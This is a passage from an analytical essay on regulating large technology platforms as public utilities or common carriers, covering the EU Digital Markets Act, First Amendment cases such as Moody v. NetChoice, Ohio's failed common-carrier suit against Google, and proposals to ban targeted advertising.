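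3. **The technology is uniform and stable.** Otherwise, it is hard to tell a price difference that reflects real costs from one that is discriminatory.
4. **The network is already built.** A duty to share it then has less new investment to discourage.
5. **Demand for each firm's service is stable.** Regulators often set a price by dividing the revenue a company needs by its expected sales. Some small telephone companies exploited this by attracting free conference and chat lines after their rates were set. In one case, incoming calls rose from 15,000 minutes to 6.4 million in five months.

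Yoo concludes that broadband is a poor candidate, but he does not say how much each condition should count. Platform services also vary. Amazon's storage and delivery for sellers is close to a commodity service, but placement in its search results is not, because only one product can come first. In *EU Big Tech Laws* (2026), Alexandre de Streel, a law professor at the University of Namur in Belgium, thinks the difficulties Yoo identifies are "even more acute" for digital platforms, which combine many services and keep changing. He nevertheless supports opening them up.

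### Europe's Digital Markets Act

The European Union has imposed duties of this kind since March 2024 through its Digital Markets Act, which regulates "gatekeepers" in markets such as search, app stores and social networks. The Act presumes that a very large company is a gatekeeper if one of its services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. De Streel counts seven companies and 23 of their services that the European Commission has designated. The Act thus sets numerical thresholds, which Rahman's definition lacks, but gives the Commission some discretion in applying them. Microsoft persuaded the Commission that Bing was not an important gateway despite its size, and the Commission designated Apple's iPad software even though it had too few users.

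The three-year requirement would not fully solve Thierer's MySpace problem. MySpace led social networking from about 2005 until Facebook overtook it in 2008, so a rule like this might have first applied to MySpace just as it began to decline.

De Streel compares the Act with two kinds of utility law. The older kind accepted a monopoly and controlled its prices, and the newer kind opens a bottleneck to competitors. The Act belongs with the newer kind. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above a rival's, and they must open parts of their systems to other firms and let users remove preinstalled apps. Some provisions require "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which brings back the price question that Yoo raised. But the Act has no general firewall, and the Commission can consider a breakup only after at least three violations in eight years. The EU also has not adopted the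 ban on targeted advertising that Rahman and Teachout proposed.

Europe is therefore testing the access duties, the part of Rahman's plan that he trusts least. If they fail, his public obligations will look weaker, but the case for firewalls might look stronger. If they succeed, they will show that an agency can enforce equal access, but not that Amazon should stop selling its own products.

The Act treats market entry in the opposite way to the Civil Aeronautics Board, placing duties on incumbents and none on newcomers. De Streel says it has already significantly changed Apple's and Google's mobile systems in Europe, but he presents greater competition as something the law should produce, not as a measured result. He mentions ChatGPT as a disruptive challenger to Google Search, but OpenAI released it in November 2022, well before enforcement began.

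Counting new app stores would not settle the question either, because a rival store on the iPhone competes with Apple's store but also makes the iPhone more useful. Yoo warns that companies with guaranteed access to a network may have less reason to build their own. The Act could therefore increase competition among app stores on the iPhone while weakening competition from rivals to the iPhone itself, which is close to what Thierer feared. To detect that, a study would need to track investment in alternatives to the iPhone as well as the new stores' share of sales.

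The effect on innovation is easier to see in delayed products. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back three features from EU users that year, including its AI system, Apple Intelligence, because of uncertainty about the Act. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones the following spring. Apple opposed the law and had an interest in making it look burdensome, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to technical problems and how much was a bargaining tactic. A late feature also does not show that a company has invested less in research, which would be the more serious harm.

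Enforcement has already required the detailed supervision that Yoo predicted. In March 2025 the Commission adopted two decisions specifying how Apple must open its mobile system to other companies, one of them about connected devices such as watches. The following month it fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside its store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between personalized advertising and a paid subscription. Meta had by then added a free version that used less personal data, and the Commission then examined whether that version complied.

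The fines are some evidence against early capture. The Commission also hears complaints from competitors and civil society groups, much as Bagg would recommend, although it starts with persuasion and relies on gatekeepers' own compliance reports. But two years is a short time to judge a regulator. Most of the gatekeepers are also American companies with less political weight in Brussels than in Washington, where a commission would be regulating some of the country's largest employers and biggest spenders on lobbying.

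## Would common-carrier duties violate the First Amendment?

An American version of Europe's rules would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over private speech, including that of companies. Critics think this rules out common-carrier duties for any platform that selects what its users see. The consumer-rights group Public Knowledge (2023), the technology think tank TechFreedom (2023) and Yoo, in *Brief of Professor Christopher S. Yoo as Amicus Curiae*, made this argument to the Supreme Court when it was considering two state laws on social media. Their briefs attack those laws and the general theory that a social network can be a carrier, without criticizing Rahman by name.

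The critics say that a social network that hides posts claiming a fruit diet cures cancer is exercising editorial discretion, a speaker's or publisher's freedom to choose what to include, exclude and promote. This freedom can cover material written by others, such as readers' letters in a newspaper. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticized. In 1995, the Court let the organizers of a Boston parade turn away a gay and lesbian group, even though they were lenient about who else could march.

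A duty to carry all comers would override the network's choice by forcing it to show the diet posts, and a duty of equal treatment would stop it from moving them to the bottom of the feed. Public Knowledge adds that the duties would also hurt users, because harassment drives people off platforms. TechFreedom cites an estimate that Twitter's app lost about 13 percent of its daily users in the year after Elon Musk bought the company and loosened its moderation. Musk changed much else about Twitter, including its name, so the figure is weak evidence of the effect of moderation alone.

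A legislature cannot avoid the First Amendment problem by calling the network a common carrier. Yoo and Public Knowledge both quote Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote in a 1996 cable television case that the label "has no real First Amendment consequences". Even actual utilities have speech rights. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped California from making a gas and electric company send out a consumer group's material with its own newsletter.

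A telephone company can be a common carrier because it doesn't choose among its customers' calls, so a duty to connect them doesn't change anything the company itself is saying. Public Knowledge therefore supports common-carrier duties for broadband, internet calls and text messages.

Yoo's brief also challenges the idea that a platform's power weakens its speech rights. In *Tornillo* the Court protected the newspaper even though it might have had a local monopoly. The Court has made exceptions for broadcasting, where frequencies are limited, and for cable, where one company controlled the wire into the home. Yoo argues that both exceptions depended on physical limits that social networks don't have. If so, Rahman's conditions of necessity and vulnerability may be good reasons to regulate a platform, but they do not reduce its speech rights.

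Yoo points out that the Court abandoned the old category of businesses "affected with a public interest" in 1934, when it upheld New York's control of milk prices. This point is less damaging to Rahman because the decision left legislatures freer to regulate ordinary businesses.

### Moody v. NetChoice

Texas and Florida passed the two laws in 2021, after complaints that platforms were silencing conservatives. Texas's law barred large platforms from removing, demoting or otherwise restricting posts based on the posts' viewpoint. Florida's law prohibited platforms from banning political candidates or using ranking algorithms on posts by or about them. Both laws also required platforms to give users reasons for removing or altering their posts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, and another upheld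 Texas's, reasoning that content moderation is "not speech".

Writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan rejected that reasoning. She wrote that Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage each combine other people's posts into the platform's own expressive product, even though the platforms accept nearly everything. Texas had said openly that it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms, and the majority held that a state may not restrict private speech for that purpose.

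The Court nevertheless set aside both appeals rulings and sent the cases back. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law as a whole, so the lower courts should have compared each law's unconstitutional uses with its legitimate ones. They had considered only the main feeds of the biggest platforms. Nobody had determined whether the laws also covered direct messages or how they affected other kinds of service. Kagan's examples of such services included online marketplaces and ride-hailing, both of which Rahman wants to regulate.

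All nine justices agreed to send the cases back, but only five joined everything Kagan wrote about feeds. The majority did not decide how strict a test such laws must pass in general, because Texas's purpose failed even the easier one. It also did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behavior, without any content standards of the platform's own. That leaves room for Rahman's objection to ranking designed to hold people's attention, though perhaps not much, because Facebook's ranking also reflects its rules on hate speech and misinformation. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, complained that the majority had not addressed the states' common-carrier argument.

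The next major platform case, *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), was about ownership. The Court upheld a federal law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They used intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. They found that protecting the data of 170 million American users from China justified the law.

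Congress had also worried that China might manipulate what TikTok showed people, but the Court found that Congress would have passed the law solely to keep China from collecting users' data. The case therefore gives some support to rules about who owns a platform and what it does with data. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and a law regulating Amazon or Google could not rely on the threat from a foreign adversary.

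### Newspapers and shopping centers

Rahman's allies think platforms resemble shopping centers more than newspapers. In *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980), the Supreme Court let California protect students collecting signatures in a private mall against the owner's wishes. The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, says in *Open Markets Files Amicus Brief Defending States’ Authority to Regulate Tech Platforms* that platforms, like mall owners, mainly try to bring buyers and sellers together. The group defended the government's long-standing power to designate common carriers, but did not support the Texas and Florida laws themselves. It wants that power used against companies that favor their own products.

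Law and History Scholars (2024), a group that included Zephyr Teachout, Tim Wu and Lawrence Lessig, went further and asked the Court to affirm the ruling for Texas and hold that the state's general ban on viewpoint censorship was constitutional on its face. They took no position on the exceptions in Texas's law or on Florida's law, and said they would not support such laws in their own states. They acknowledged that the Texas rule would stop platforms from removing posts by Holocaust deniers. They wanted to preserve the power to pass nondiscrimination laws because they feared a broad right of editorial discretion would also block rules on children's social media, AI and monopoly.

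The Court did not give them that outcome, and its majority expected Texas to lose over the main feeds. Yoo explains that the mall comparison fails there because people constantly blame platforms for what they carry or remove, whereas nobody assumed that the mall's owner agreed with the students. TechFreedom adds that the *PruneYard* justices distinguished a mall from a newspaper because the California rule did not intrude on an editor's work.

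The scholars have a better argument about telephones. Suppose a phone company used new technology to mute every call about abortion access. If it could call this editorial discretion, the First Amendment might protect it from the nondiscrimination duties that apply to phone companies now. TechFreedom accepts something close to this for broadband, saying that a provider that openly offers an edited service is free to stop being a common carrier. Companies could then opt out of common-carrier duties, so those duties would do little to restrain a company determined to use its power over customers.

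The scholars' warning about other laws has come only partly true. NetChoice won cases against social media laws for children in California and Arkansas, but the Associated Press (2026) reported in June that a divided federal appeals court had restored an Ohio law requiring parental consent for users under 16. The Ohio law restricts who may open an account but does not regulate which posts platforms carry.

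### Ohio v. Google

On June 8, 2021, Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a court to declare Google Search a common carrier under existing Ohio law. He objected to Google's power to put its own products above competitors', a complaint much like the one from Yelp that Rahman cites. Open Markets cited the case as an example of the enforcement it wanted.

The trial judge, James Schuck, let Ohio's common-carrier claim against Google proceed in 2022 but ruled for the company on August 15, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio AG’s Suit to Regulate Search as Public Utility* (2025), he found that Google does not transport property and does not offer its search results indifferently. Ohio appealed two weeks later.

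At the April 2026 hearing, the presiding appeals judge, Andrew King, wondered whether a win for Ohio would also expose AI services such as ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation (Bloomberg Law, *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback*, 2026).

Ohio lost again on June 8, 2026, five years to the day after it had sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) prints long extracts from King's opinion. Ohio law has a two-part test, and Google failed both parts:

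- **Carrying.** A carrier moves someone else's property and delivers it unaltered. A user sends Google a few words and gets back a page that Google has built from its own index and ranking. King wrote that carriers "do not create the cargo they transport".
- **Serving all alike.** Courts have usually enforced this duty by checking that a carrier's prices are fair. Google charges searchers nothing, so a court would have to control the results themselves.

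The second point is a version of the price problem Yoo found in equal-treatment duties for broadband. When there is no price, a regulator can regulate only the ranking, which is where the speech objection is strongest.

King also thought that carrier status might conflict with federal communications law and would invite a First Amendment challenge by making Google display or promote results it would rather leave out. Yost has since left office. In *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, the law professor Goldman (2026), a harsh critic of the suit, guessed that the office would not pursue the case without him.

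The ruling does not decide whether a legislature could enact Rahman's scheme. King applied a judge-made definition, which a statute could replace. He noted that *Munn v. Illinois*, the grain-elevator case, gave legislatures wider power than courts have to regulate businesses of public importance. The possible conflict with federal law limits Ohio but not Congress. King suggested that Google's influence might justify narrow legislation on transparency or specific harms.

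A statute would not remove the First Amendment problem, and Goldman reads the opinion as a warning to legislatures as well. But King was concerned with rules that control search results. He had no reason to consider a rule that separates Google's businesses or limits its use of personal data.

### Banning targeted advertising

The ban on targeted advertising that Rahman and Teachout proposed in their 2020 essay would avoid most of the First Amendment objections to common-carrier duties, because platforms would still decide what to publish, rank and remove.

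Rahman and Zephyr Teachout compare Facebook to a library that makes money by watching its readers, and so puts the most inflammatory books at the front. If the library had to earn its money another way, they argue, nobody would need to tell the librarian which books to display. They therefore expect a ban on targeted advertising to avoid what they call "the thornier questions of content moderation".

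The second half of the essay argues that the government has often protected public debate by regulating the channels that carry it. In 1792 Congress opened the mail to newspapers of every political view. In 1945 the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to the Associated Press, whose members could keep its news from their competitors. The Court rejected the agency's defense that applying the law violated freedom of the press. It later upheld rules that required cable companies to carry local television stations.

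The Associated Press case fits Rahman and Teachout's proposal well, because the order opened the agency to more newspapers without making anyone print a story. The cable case is less helpful because, although the rules did override a company's choice of channels, the Court upheld them by a single vote, as an economic measure to preserve free local television. Rahman and Teachout acknowledged that First Amendment objections needed more study, and they did not analyze their ban under the law on advertising.

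Advertising that proposes a sale is commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. The usual test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on electric utilities promoting the use of electricity. Under that test, the government needs a substantial reason to restrict truthful advertising for a legal product. The restriction must also directly serve that purpose and go no further than necessary.

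For example, a shop selling running shoes could still advertise beside an article about marathons, but it could no longer pay Facebook to find people whose online activity suggests that they run. The shop could still reach runners, and Facebook would have less reason to track people, which would directly protect privacy. The restriction would do less for public debate, because ordinary advertising also earns more when people stay longer. Calming public debate is also a risky justification because it sounds like Texas's wish to change the mix of opinions.

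*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is a harder precedent. Vermont had barred drug companies from using pharmacy records to market their products to doctors, while letting researchers and others use the same records. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it singled out certain speakers and a certain kind of message. A law that barred a few platforms from using personal data in advertising, but let them use it for everything else, would have a similar weakness. A general limit on collecting the data would be easier to defend.

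Political campaigns and charities also buy targeted advertisements, and much of what they say has full First Amendment protection. A ban on targeted advertising would make it more expensive for a little-known candidate to find supporters. Exempting political advertisements would create another problem, because the rule would depend on an advertisement's content. Lawmakers would do better to cover all targeted advertising and defend the ban as a privacy measure. *TikTok v. Garland* gives that approach some support, but the outcome would be uncertain.

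### From public options to carrying every post

Public Knowledge, which opposed the Texas and Florida laws, accepts that courts may uphold economic regulation of media companies if it has good evidence behind it and a purpose unrelated to what they say. On that basis, Rahman's remedies run roughly from least to most exposed to a speech challenge:

1. **Public options.** A government service does not restrict any company's speech. But the First Amendment would bind the government as its operator, so a public social network could not remove lawful posts for their viewpoint. A public marketplace or broadband service would have much less trouble.
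2. **Firewalls and fair commercial terms.** These control what a company owns and what it charges for services such as delivery. Barring Amazon from selling its own kitchen scales restricts trade, not speech. Stopping Google from showing its own restaurant reviews in search results would be harder to defend.
3. **Limits on data and targeted advertising.** These affect speech indirectly and would probably face at least an intermediate test. A tax on data collection would also be vulnerable if it fell on only a few media companies. In 1983 the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on the largest newspapers.
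4. **Audits and explanations.** *Moody* left open how much platforms must disclose. The two appeals courts disagreed about whether explaining every removal was too great a burden. A confidential audit of a ranking system would probably intrude less.
5. **Search neutrality.** Requiring Amazon to label paid placement is fairly safe, since it prevents deception. A rule against favoring its own products does not depend on anyone's opinions, but it still changes the ranking. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a shop's ranking of kitchen scales is as expressive as a news feed.
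6. **A duty to carry and promote posts of every viewpoint.** After *Moody*, this would almost certainly fail for feeds like Facebook's, though it might survive for private messages. Rahman and Teachout did not ask for such a duty in their essay.
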